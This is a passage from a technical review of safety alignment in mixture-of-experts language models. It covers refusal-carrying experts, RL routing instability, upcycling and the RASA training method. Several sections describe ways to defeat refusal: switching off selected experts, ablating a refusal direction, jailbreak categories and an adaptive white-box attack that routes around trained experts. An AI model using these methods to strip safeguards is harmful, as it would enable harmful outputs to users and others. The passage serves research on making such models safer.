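The two papers' effect sizes are hard to reconcile. *SAFEX* lowered refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B by 22 points with 12 experts, while Siddiky and colleagues needed 57 experts to lower it by 20. In Qwen1.5-MoE, *SAFEX* lowered it by 22.4 points with 5 experts, while Siddiky and colleagues lowered it by only 12 points with 53 gradient-ranked experts. *SAFEX* selected its experts by frequency too, so gradients always finding more important experts cannot explain the difference. The gap may come from the prompts, since *SAFEX* compared plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, while Siddiky and colleagues compared malicious prompts with benign ones. *SAFEX* also reports only the refusal rate, so some of the responses it no longer counts as refusals could be broken text. Running both methods on the same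 prompts with the same judge would show which explanation is right.

When Siddiky and colleagues switched off ten gradient-ranked experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model lost only one refusal, and switching off random sets removed fewer on average. Switching off a dozen arbitrary experts should therefore have almost no effect on refusal in that model, so general damage is unlikely to explain the 22-point fall in *SAFEX*.

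### What one expert's output carries

Researchers can also measure an expert's contribution to refusal from the vector it adds to the hidden state. In dense models, earlier researchers found a refusal direction by comparing the average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, and showed that removing it eliminates most refusals. Marbut and colleagues found the same in the MoE models GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. With the direction removed, the attack success rate reached between 65% and 95%, depending on the model and the system prompt.

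They then derived directions from the outputs of individual experts and measured how much of the layer-level effect each could reproduce. A single expert's direction reproduced 78% of the effect on average when they could choose any layer and token position, but 54% when they had to use the same location as the layer-level direction. If the layer-level attack success rate were 80%, the single-expert rates would be about 62% and 43%.

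The lower figure suggests that much of the refusal signal at that location comes from outside the layer's own experts. The hidden state there also contains the output of the layer's attention step and everything earlier layers added. Combining the directions of all the selected experts did not close the gap, since both fixed-location methods recovered between 54% and 61%. Some of the remainder may come from experts in earlier layers, so the result does not cleanly separate the experts' contribution to refusal from that of attention.

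The fixed-location methods recovered 76% of the effect on average without a system prompt, but only 46% with one that mentioned safety. Attention carries information from the system prompt to later tokens, so it may contribute more to refusal when the instructions call for it. Marbut and colleagues did not isolate attention, so this is a guess.

The 78% is a ratio of attack success rates, so harmful requests the model would have answered anyway also count towards recovery. The expert also receives a hidden state that may already encode the decision to refuse, and its output may only repeat that decision. The 78% is therefore not necessarily the expert's share of the refusing. Several experts could each recover 78% in this way, so the percentages for different experts cannot be added together.

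Marbut and colleagues made every expert process every token, including tokens the router would have sent elsewhere, so that they could obtain a direction for rarely used experts. A useful direction therefore shows that an expert can express the refusal signal when it runs, but the expert may seldom run on harmful requests in ordinary use.

The free search considered only experts whose selection frequency differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Even so, Marbut and colleagues concluded that routing statistics do not reliably predict which experts give effective directions. Siddiky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by switching experts off. Because the methods are so different, the two results together are stronger evidence against relying on frequency than either alone.

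### Do a few experts hold refusal?

A few experts can affect refusal far more than their number would suggest, but for most of the models tested it is too strong to say that refusal is located in them. Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused more than 70% of plain harmful requests after *SAFEX* switched off twelve experts, and also after Siddiky and colleagues switched off 57. The evidence for the stronger claim is best in OLMoE, where switching off 21 experts removed 25 of the model's 34 refusals, but OLMoE refused only about a third of the requests to begin with.

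Methods that act on whole experts also have weaker effects than those that act on the hidden state. Marbut and colleagues report attack success rates of 20–40% in most tests for earlier methods that force or suppress particular experts, compared with 65–95% when they intervened on a whole layer. If refusal were confined to a few experts, the gap should be much smaller. Their results fit better with a signal that many components write to and read from, with some experts contributing much more than others. Switching experts off shows only that refusal depends on them. To show that they are enough to produce it, researchers would have to restore those experts in a model that no longer refuses, or transplant them into one.

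Someone choosing which experts to train needs to know which ones would gain most from training, and these may not be the experts that matter most to refusal now. If preference training missed an expert because that expert runs only on unusual wordings, a removal test on plain requests would miss it too, since switching it off would barely change refusal of those requests.

According to its published abstract, *SAFEX* trained LoRA adapters on three sets of experts: the control group alone, the control and detection groups together, and all experts. The conference slides add that it then merged "safe" and "toxic" updates into the experts' weights, adding the safe ones to strengthen refusal and subtracting the toxic ones to suppress harmful answers. Both sources report better refusal under adversarial prompts, but neither gives separate figures for the three sets. Those figures could help locate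 refusal in the model, because they would show whether training a few safety-critical experts works as well as training all of them.

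## Does alignment developed on dense models carry over to sparse ones?

Researchers developed RLHF and DPO on dense models, which have no router to train. Applying these methods to an MoE model could fail in three ways. Training could become unstable because the router keeps changing. Training could run smoothly but leave the model refusing less reliably than a comparable dense one. Or converting a dense model that already refuses into an MoE model could remove that behavior. The evidence on stability is the most detailed, though it comes from mathematics and programming tasks.

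### Why a changing router upsets reinforcement learning

Generating answers is slow, so trainers usually generate a large batch and use it for several updates. After the first update, the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's gradient by an importance ratio,

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid q, a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid q, a_{<t})},$$

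where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer. A ratio of 1.1 means that the current model is 10% more likely to write that token. Because the correction is reliable only near 1, the algorithms also clip it. In the GRPO runs that Alibaba's Qwen team used as a baseline, a token in a good answer stopped contributing once its ratio rose above 1.27, and a token in a bad answer once its ratio fell below 0.8.

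In a dense model, a small update changes these ratios slightly. In an MoE model, the same update can push an expert out of the top eight, so that a different expert helps compute the token's probability. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed roughly 10% of the experts that ran on the same answer, or about 38 of the 384 expert runs per token. Clipping offers only partial protection, because the ratio has no upper limit for tokens in bad answers. If a swapped expert makes such a token ten times more likely, its gradient counts ten times as much. Without a remedy, GRPO did not converge properly on this model.

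Differences between generation and training software also change routing, because rounding can decide which of two nearly tied experts runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then passed the same text through Megatron with the same weights. For 94% of tokens, at least one layer selected different experts, and on average about 6 of the 48 layers did. If a typical difference swaps one of the eight experts a layer selects, rounding changes less than 2% of expert runs, so an update seems to disturb routing far more than rounding does.

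Rounding still has a measurable effect. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between SGLang's and Megatron's token probabilities at 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. Making Megatron use the experts that SGLang had selected lowered the MoE figure to 0.00075, which removed more than four-fifths of the difference between the two models.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why large ratios do so much damage. The reward belongs to a whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios. That product varies too much to use, so algorithms approximate it as 1 plus the sum of each ratio's difference from 1. With two tokens, the approximation gives 1.02 instead of 1.0201 when both ratios are 1.01, but 3 instead of 4 when both are 2. Token-by-token training is therefore sound only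 while the ratios stay close to 1, and a change of experts can suddenly move them far from it.

### Averaging the ratio or fixing the route

GSPO, the algorithm that the Qwen team introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid q)}\right)^{1/|a|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, with $|a|$ the number of tokens. If one token in a 2,000-token answer becomes twice as likely, GRPO gives that token a ratio of 2, while GSPO's ratio for the answer is 1.00035. GSPO clips whole answers. It discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster. The Qwen team reports using GSPO to train Qwen3 models.

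*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that the average over an answer's tokens would stay stable even if 10% of them switched experts. This is plausible if some switches raise a token's probability and others lower it, but the effects would add up if they all went in the same direction. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), however, warns that extreme token ratios can still dominate the likelihood of a whole answer. GSPO also changes only how much weight each answer gets, so the gradient can still go to experts that were not used to generate it.

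Routing replay prevents that by training with recorded expert selections. In Ma and colleagues' version, the program that generated the answer records the selections. The current router still sets the gate weights among the recorded experts, so it keeps learning. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which they had first fine-tuned on instructions. Each score is the best average on four mathematics benchmarks during a run of up to 180 steps.

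| Method | Updates per batch | Best average score | Step at which training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 48.8 | 120 |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.8 | none |
| GRPO with replay | 8 | 68.1 | none |
| GSPO with replay | 8 | 69.0 | none |
| GRPO | 1 | 62.2 | 60 |
| GRPO with a correction for the two programs | 1 | 66.2 | 105 |
| GRPO with replay | 1 | 71.8 | none |

Replay slowed training by only 3.45%. It also prevented collapse on software engineering tasks and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another MoE model. Adding replay to GSPO improved its score by 2.2 points, which suggests that averaging the ratios does not fully solve the problem. However, it is impossible to tell from single runs how much of that gain is due to chance.

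Replay's drawback is that it trains a slightly different model from the one users will get. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues point out that the deployed model will select experts with its current router, while replay optimises the model as it behaves on recorded routes. They compared recording the routes in the generating program, as Ma and colleagues did, with recording them in the training program just before the updates. Recording in the training program leaves the first update of each batch unbiased. It worked better with two updates per batch, while recording in the generating program worked better with four or eight. Without replay, training with two or four updates per batch collapsed early.

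The two teams disagree about training with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues found that replay did not improve results in this setting if the algorithm corrected for the difference between the programs. They suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short, and that their own lower-precision generation was a harder test. However, Ma and colleagues also tried a correction. Their instruction-tuned model still collapsed at step 105, while their base model did not collapse and came within 1.5 points of the run with replay. Whether replay is needed here may depend as much on the starting model as on the algorithm.

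*PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small predictor to each router that estimates how its selections will change over the next few updates. The model generates answers with the predicted experts, and training replays those expert selections, so replay can include experts that the router is only beginning to select. Trained this way with GRPO, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base scored 40.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 12.3 percentage points above ordinary replay and 9.4 above GSPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over ordinary replay amounts to fewer than four problems.

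These results show that reinforcement learning can run stably on an MoE model, but refusal training may need different settings. In the Qwen team's GSPO runs, clipping stopped the model from learning from a good answer once the answer's average per-token ratio exceeded 1.0004. This limit allows a 10,000-token solution to become about 55 times more likely within one batch, but a 100-token refusal only 4% more likely. It would restrict a reasoning model less if the model writes at length before refusing, but anyone using GSPO to train short refusals would probably have to widen the clipping range.

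### DPO on a sparse model

DPO avoids most of this trouble. Its answers come from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't need to correct for the model that generated them. A change of experts can shift the probability ratio between the model and its reference, but the gradient is still exact for the current routing. The factor on a pair's gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, never exceeds $\beta$, so a sudden change in routing cannot make one pair count ten times as much as it did at the start.

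An early test on an MoE model supports this. *OLMoE* (2024) describes the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, whose developers fine-tuned it on example answers and then applied DPO. They tried both stages with and without a load-balancing loss, a penalty that keeps the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. The penalty was essential in pretraining, because without it the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. After DPO, however, the average over seven benchmarks was slightly higher without the penalty (57.7 against 57.1), as was the score on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal (82.6 against 82.1). Differences this small could be chance, but the runs show that the penalty is not necessary for DPO.

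The developers also found that overall use of the experts stayed about the same after fine-tuning and DPO. Up to 60% of the final expert selections were already in place after the first 1% of pretraining, which may explain why later training changes them so little. Stable overall use can be consistent with the 10% change per update in Qwen's reinforcement learning. If two experts swap similar numbers of tokens, each still processes about as many as before, even though many tokens now go to a different expert. DPO could therefore send harmful requests to different experts without changing overall use much.

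The OLMoE and Qwen recipes both score the whole model's answer, and neither selects experts by their role in refusal. Routing replay does limit which experts are updated, but it selects the ones used to generate the answer, whether or not they affect refusal.

### Do sparse models refuse as well as dense ones?

*OLMoE* also allows a rough comparison with dense models from the same developers. OLMo-1B has about as many parameters as OLMoE-1B-7B uses per token, and OLMo-7B has about as many as OLMoE-1B-7B contains in total. The table gives their XSTest scores as F1, which falls when a model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

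| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on example answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (dense) | 67.6 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (MoE) | 59.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 80.8 | 86.1 | 87.5 |

After each stage of training, OLMoE scored between the two dense models, as might be expected from its size. DPO lowered its score by 1.5 points, but it also lowered the dense OLMo-1B's score by 2.1, so the drop does not indicate a problem with sparsity. KTO, a different preference method, raised OLMoE's score to 86.6. The comparison with the dense models is not fully fair, because OLMoE's developers fine-tuned it with an improved version of the data and procedure they had used for those models.

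Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-RBench*, controlled the fine-tuning more tightly. They removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and trained MoE and dense models on the rest with the same settings. They gave the models harmful instructions from four test sets and had three automated judges score the responses. The MoE models were about as safe as dense models of similar size. The clearest difference was between the smallest MoE model, which uses 350 million parameters per token, and its dense counterpart with 410 million, where the MoE model was safer.

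Chen and colleagues left out safety examples, so their result mainly reflects how harmful a model is after ordinary instruction training. It cannot show whether safety training works equally well on both architectures. A very small model may also seem safe because it writes too poorly to give useful help. The paper reports that MoE models were 2.41% more robust to adversarial attacks on average, but those tests measured whether a model could classify how two sentences relate and did not involve jailbreaks.

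The pairs also differed in more than sparsity. One MoE family, MoLM, selects parts of its attention layers as well as feed-forward experts for each token. The other, LlamaMoE, came from LLaMA-2-7B, while its dense counterpart was OpenLlama-3B, a separate model. *SAFEX*'s more recent comparison of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-32B has the same weakness.

Adding more released models would not solve this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies how the form of safety-training answers affects false refusals, trains base models for its main analysis because developers do not disclose the alignment data behind their released models. It found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a dense model, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. If another developer's dense model refuses nearly all such requests, a gap between a dense and an MoE release may come entirely from differences in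 safety training.

A fairer test would give the same safety training to a dense model and an MoE model pretrained on the same data. *OLMoE* describes a suitable pair: a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE model that uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token, both trained on the same 130 billion tokens. They were compared only on capability, and the MoE model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the training. The two models therefore differ in ability even though they are matched for computation, and a more capable model may recognise harmful requests better for reasons unrelated to its experts. Adding a dense model trained for longer, until it matched the MoE model's ability, would help to separate the effect of ability from that of the experts.

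### Copying an aligned layer into every expert

A developer can also start from a dense model that already refuses and convert it. In upcycling, the developer copies the dense model's feed-forward layer into every expert and adds a new router. Let $F(x)$ be the output of the dense layer. Every expert then computes $E_i(x) = F(x)$, and if the gate weights sum to one, as they do in Qwen3, the MoE layer gives

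$$\sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,F(x) = F(x)\sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x) = F(x).$$

All the experts in a layer are identical, so the output is the same whichever ones the router selects. Because this holds in every layer, the new model assigns every answer the same probability as the dense model does, apart from rounding. It refuses the same requests, and rewording a request cannot route it to an expert that hasn't learned to refuse. It also answers every jailbreak that worked on the dense model.

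The layer's output depends on the gate weights. Chen and colleagues describe the common design in which the router uses its softmax scores without rescaling them. With eight experts, two of them active, a new router that scores every expert similarly would give each a weight of about 1/8. The layer would then output about a quarter of $F(x)$, and the model could lose much of its ability as well as its refusal behavior until further training repaired it. If a shared expert is also a full copy and the routed weights sum to one, the output is $2F(x)$, so the developer has to scale it down.

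Splitting the dense layer into experts, as in LlamaMoE, differs from copying it because each token then passes through only part of the original layer. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of contributions from thousands of internal units, which splitting divides among the experts. In the version with 16 experts and two active, each token uses an eighth of the original units if the split is even, and any units that supported refusal may be among those it doesn't use. LlamaMoE's developers continued pretraining after the split. A developer who did both to an aligned model would have to check whether its refusal came back.

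Identical experts diverge once training resumes because they process different tokens. At first, $E_j(x) - \bar{E}(x)$ in the router's gradient is zero for every expert, so a preference loss does not train the router. Each expert does receive a gradient from the tokens it processes. These gradients add up to the one the single dense layer would have received, so with eight equally used experts, each gets an eighth of it on average. Once the experts differ, the router starts to learn which to select.

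If later safety training misses an expert in an MoE model trained from scratch, that expert may never have learned to support refusal. In a model upcycled from an aligned dense model, every expert starts with the dense model's weights, so a missed expert will tend to refuse as the dense model did, though other training, such as long training on ordinary text, could weaken this tendency.

Upcycled models usually get a lot of further training. The OLMoE developers upcycled OLMo-1B into a model with eight experts, two of them active, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. An equivalent MoE model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to overtake it at around 600 billion. Adding noise to the copied weights, which might have helped the experts diverge, did not improve performance. The experiment measured capability, not refusal, and started from a model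 without safety training.

Copied experts may remain fairly similar even after long training. OLMoE's experts specialise strongly in certain kinds of text, such as scientific papers, while Mixtral's do not. OLMoE's developers suggest that this is because Mixtral reportedly began as copies of the dense model Mistral. If so, refusal might also be spread more evenly across Mixtral's experts. Experiments that remove experts give mixed evidence for this. Siddiky and colleagues removed most of OLMoE's refusals but hardly any of Mixtral's, whereas *SAFEX* lowered Mixtral's refusal rate considerably by switching off two experts, which would be surprising if the experts were interchangeable.

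### Where dense models store refusal

The experts' role in alignment also depends on how much safety training changes the feed-forward layers, which an MoE model splits into experts. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) measured this in dense models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They copied selected weights from each of two safety-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters into a counterpart that lacked the safety training, then counted refusals by hand.

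The largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B and 100 harmful prompts that this model refused but its counterpart answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. In smaller tests on both pairs of models, copying the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. In the largest test, copying either set alone failed to restore refusals for at least 31 prompts. Some refusals therefore need both sets together, or other weights that Zong and colleagues did not copy.

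The feed-forward weights also caused most of the over-refusal. With them, the model refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. Zong and colleagues had picked these prompts because the safety-trained model refused them and its counterpart did not, so the rate on ordinary harmless requests would be much lower. These models also have several times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, which may account for part of the feed-forward weights' larger effect.

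Refusal was spread unevenly across the network's layers. Among groups of four layers, the aligned model's feed-forward weights in layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, but only 13 of 100. Adding groups one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, raised the total to 64 with six of the seven groups, but adding the last group lowered it to 61. Weights from the aligned model can therefore interfere with each other, so methods that align experts one at a time may be wrong to assume that the benefits will add up.

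If MoE models resemble the dense models that Zong and colleagues tested, safety training will mostly change the experts, with a smaller share of the change in the attention layers, which run for every token. Marbut and colleagues found that much of the refusal signal at a given point in an MoE model comes from outside that layer's experts. This is compatible with the prediction, because experts in earlier layers may have produced that signal. Zong and colleagues tested no MoE models and say it is unclear whether their result extends to sparser designs.

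The same method would work on a safety-trained MoE model and its counterpart without safety training. Researchers could copy only the experts from the first model into the second, then only the routers, and count refusals each time. If the routers alone restored many refusals, that would suggest an alignment shortcut.

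## Does whole-network training repair unsafe experts or route around them?

Liang and colleagues suspected that safety training on a whole MoE model can produce an alignment shortcut, in which training reroutes harmful requests to other experts instead of repairing the unsafe ones. To test this, they retrained OLMoE and then routed jailbreak prompts through the experts that the original model had used. If training had repaired those experts, the retrained model should still refuse.

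Training can leave a harmful ability in place even in a dense model, which has no router. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small dense model, write less toxic text. They found that the model kept the toxic abilities it had learned in pretraining but bypassed them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied four dense models and found that lower activation of "toxic" neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from activation shifts spread across all the feed-forward neurons. In an MoE model, part of such a bypass could lie in the routing, where researchers can record the router's choices and force different ones.

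### Forcing the original routes

Liang and colleagues used three categories of jailbreak: obfuscated text, nested fiction and persuasion. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE selected in each layer while reading each prompt, then forced a retrained model to use the same experts while reading the same prompt. Once the retrained model began to write its answer, its own routers selected the experts.

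The paper that introduced RASA compares it with full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter. RASA alternates between training selected experts and training the routers. The table gives harmlessness, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer.

| Jailbreak category | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
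|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Using the original routes lowered harmlessness by 0.38 to 0.46 after full fine-tuning, but by only 0.04 to 0.06 after RASA. Much of the safety from full fine-tuning therefore depended on the new routes.

The improvement did not depend entirely on the new routes. With the original routes, the fully fine-tuned model still scored 0.54 to 0.61, above the original model in every category. Liang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning repaired some experts, though not enough. On nested fiction, 0.44 of the 0.90 gain remained, but on obfuscated text only 0.14 of the 0.52 gain did. Some of the remaining gain may also come from the attention layers, which full fine-tuning changes too, or from the new routers,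 which were in use while the model wrote its responses.

The fall could also come from a mismatch between experts and routers. They train together, so forcing old routes on new experts might disrupt the model whether or not it had learned a shortcut. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, provide an indirect check. They fine-tuned OLMoE in two ways on the same data, then swapped the two models' routers. The average score over nine benchmarks went from 31.41 to 31.29 in one model and from 30.57 to 30.86 in the other. OLMoE can evidently work with another model's router, but about 93% of the two models' expert selections already matched, and the benchmarks did not measure refusal of jailbreaks.

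RASA's small fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because RASA hardly changed the routes. On jailbreak prompts, the KL divergence between the new and original routing was 0.004 to 0.006 after RASA and 0.022 to 0.054 after full fine-tuning. Forcing the original routes therefore changed the routing much less for RASA than for full fine-tuning. The test shows that RASA's experts refuse on the routes they trained on. A fairer comparison would force both models onto routes that neither had used.

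### How much can rerouting explain?

Avoiding unsafe experts can hardly account for all of the safety gained from full fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues found that, after full fine-tuning, the model used these experts only 15% to 18% less often on jailbreak prompts, while harmlessness on nested fiction rose from 0.10 to 1.00. If the training worked mainly by avoiding unsafe experts, their use should have fallen much more.

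Two other results suggest that changing the routes is not enough. Liang and colleagues trained only OLMoE's routers, so that jailbreak prompts would follow routes more like those of requests the model refused. Harmlessness was then 0.18 on obfuscated text and 0.08 on nested fiction, both lower than in the original model. This training matched average routes and did not reward refusals, so a router trained directly on refusals might do better. Liang and colleagues also tried SteerMoE, an existing method that suppresses chosen experts while the model runs, without training. It raised harmlessness by only 0.02 to 0.04 in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

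Most likely, full fine-tuning taught some experts to refuse and also changed which experts ran, and many of the new refusals needed both changes. This is a milder claim than saying that training only routed around unsafe experts, but it still leaves a safety problem, because a prompt that moves the model back towards its old routes could undo much of the training's effect.

Liang and colleagues tested that risk with an adaptive attack that had full access to OLMoE's weights. It searched for prompts that would get a harmful answer while avoiding the experts RASA had trained. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% against the fully fine-tuned one and 12% against the one trained with RASA. Meng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning routed experts can help only on tokens that the router still sends to them, but in this test the trained experts were difficult to avoid.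 The test covered only one kind of attack on one small model.

### How RASA trains experts

RASA starts with pairs of prompts that express the same harmful intent. The model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak version. For each expert $i$, RASA compares how often it runs on the two:

$$\Delta_i = f_i(\text{answered jailbreaks}) - f_i(\text{refused plain requests}).$$

If the router selects an expert 20% of the time on the jailbreaks and 8% of the time on the plain requests, $\Delta_i$ is 0.12. Liang and colleagues call the experts with the largest differences safety-critical. RASA uses this test to find experts that may produce harmful answers. *SAFEX* uses almost the opposite test for its response-control group, to find experts that may produce refusals.

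Each round of training then has two phases:

1. RASA freezes the routers and everything else except the selected experts, and trains those experts to write refusals.
2. RASA freezes all the experts and trains the routers. The loss in this phase is a KL term that pulls the average routing on jailbreaks towards the average routing on the refused plain requests. RASA holds the second average fixed, so only the jailbreak routes have a reason to move.

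Liang and colleagues ran three such rounds. Finding the experts in OLMoE took about 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, and each training round took about four minutes on four H100s. The method needs a version of each request that the model refuses, so it cannot start from a model that answers everything.

The first phase uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{ref}}\mid q)$, where $a_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal, rather than DPO or RLHF. This loss lacks DPO's fading factor, although its gradients also shrink as the refusal becomes likely. It does not penalise drift from the original model. The comparison model also went through fine-tuning, so the forced-route test does not show whether whole-network DPO or RLHF would create a shortcut of the same size.

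Switching RASA to reinforcement learning might also require training more than the experts. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress when all the parameters shared by the experts were frozen, and that the attention layers in particular had to be trained. Refusal may be easier to learn than mathematics, but RASA also freezes attention, and training only the experts may not be enough under another loss even though it works with cross-entropy.

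### Which experts did it change?

Liang and colleagues describe the selection as the top 10% to 15% of experts in each layer. By their own count, however, 86% to 96% of the experts selected in OLMoE's training were in the first four of the model's 16 layers, and none were in the last ten. RASA made a new selection for each batch, and over a whole run it selected 234 to 265 different experts. The first four layers contain only 256 experts, so the run must have trained at least 200 of those. In those layers, RASA is closer to training every expert than to repairing a few.

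When Liang and colleagues averaged $\Delta_i$ over all batches before ranking the experts, the top 128 were spread almost evenly across the layers. They infer that routing in the early layers varies more from batch to batch, producing large differences that cancel out in the average. One possible cause is that hidden states in the first layers are still close to the original tokens, so a jailbreak's unusual wording may change the routing there before the model has processed the request's meaning.

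The early layers are also a surprising place to find refusal, because the experts whose removal damaged refusal most in Siddiky and colleagues' tests were, on average, much deeper in the network. The two findings are compatible if training an early expert changes the input to later ones, since refusal could then be trained effectively in layers other than those where the model already produces it.

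To check whether the selected experts mattered, Liang and colleagues restored those experts' original weights in an OLMoE model trained with RASA. Harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts left harmlessness at 0.92. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised its harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

The result of the first test partly reflects RASA's design. RASA trains only the selected experts and the routers, so restoring those experts removes most of what the model learned. The random control is weak for the same reason. If RASA had trained 250 of the 1,024 experts and the random set came from the whole model, about three-quarters of that set would already have had their original weights.

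Copying the retrained experts is more informative because it shows that they can produce most of the safety gain without the adjusted routers. This suggests that retraining can add refusal behavior to the experts, but it doesn't show that the original model's refusals came from them.

A different way of choosing experts gave similar results. Liang and colleagues ranked OLMoE's experts with integrated gradients, which estimates each expert's contribution to an output by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input. The overlap between their top 128 and RASA's selection, measured as the number of shared experts divided by the number in either set, was 0.58 to 0.66, against about 0.07 expected by chance. Frequency and gradients gave sharply different results in Siddiky and colleagues' tests, which compared malicious prompts with benign ones. The two methods may give more similar results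 when the comparison is between jailbreaks and plain versions of the same requests.

The overlap between jailbreak categories is harder to interpret. It was 0.31 to 0.38, and Liang and colleagues again compare it with a chance level of 0.07, concluding that different jailbreaks exploit many of the same experts. That chance level assumes a random choice from all 1,024 experts, which is about right if the sets came from the averaged ranking, since it covers all layers. But if they came from the selections used in training, the observed overlap could reflect little more than both sets being concentrated in early layers. Two sets of 128 drawn at random from the 256 experts in the first four layers would have an expected overlap of 0.33.

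### Random experts also learn to refuse

Liang and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of experts, chosen at random. OLMoE did as well on the category of jailbreak used in training as it had with RASA's selection, so that selection was not needed for a high harmlessness score. The choice of experts did make a large difference to over-refusal, which they measured on XSTest. The table's figures for full fine-tuning and random experts come from adding the reported changes to RASA's scores.

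| Training | Over-refusal, OLMoE | Over-refusal, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| RASA on one jailbreak category | 0.12–0.24 | 0.09–0.16 |
| RASA on a mixture | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Random experts | 0.34–0.93 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.72–1.00 | 0.50–0.97 |

RASA's advantage is that the model learns to refuse harmful requests while still answering most harmless ones. But on Qwen, training on the mixture made over-refusal nearly five times as common.

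Liang and colleagues argue that training randomly chosen experts makes the model safer mainly by disturbing the routing, which would be another alignment shortcut. This is possible even with frozen routers, because changing an expert alters the hidden states that later routers take as input. But the forced-route test covered only full fine-tuning and RASA, so this explanation is untested. A simpler explanation is that almost any large enough set of experts can learn to refuse nearly everything, which fits the high over-refusal equally well.

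The same problem affects the evidence about full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on nested fiction, OLMoE refused every harmless prompt in the over-refusal test. It scored 0.00 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.01 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With RASA, it scored 0.42 on MMLU and 0.64 on GSM8K. A harmlessness score of 1.00 means little for a model in this state. If the forced-route test used these models, it measured how blanket refusal depends on routing, and selective refusal may depend on routing differently.

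Developers who train a whole network normally include harmless requests with helpful answers in the training data, and DPO and RLHF both limit drift from the reference model. A fully fine-tuned OLMoE that kept its abilities and refused selectively would be a better subject for the test. It might also show a shortcut, but the shortcut could be much larger or smaller.

### Jailbreaks outside the training data

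Training on one category of jailbreak gave little protection against the others. The table shows RASA's harmlessness for each combination of training and test category, with OLMoE's score first and Qwen's second.

| Trained on | Tested on obfuscated text | Tested on nested fiction | Tested on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.47 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.09 |
| Obfuscated text | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
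| Nested fiction | 0.38 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Persuasion | 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Mixture of all three | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |

Liang and colleagues report consistent improvements on unseen jailbreaks, but their figures do not support this. Of the 12 scores on a category absent from training, six were lower than the original model's, and only two rose by more than 0.10. The model trained on the mixture did well on all three categories because the mixture included all three.

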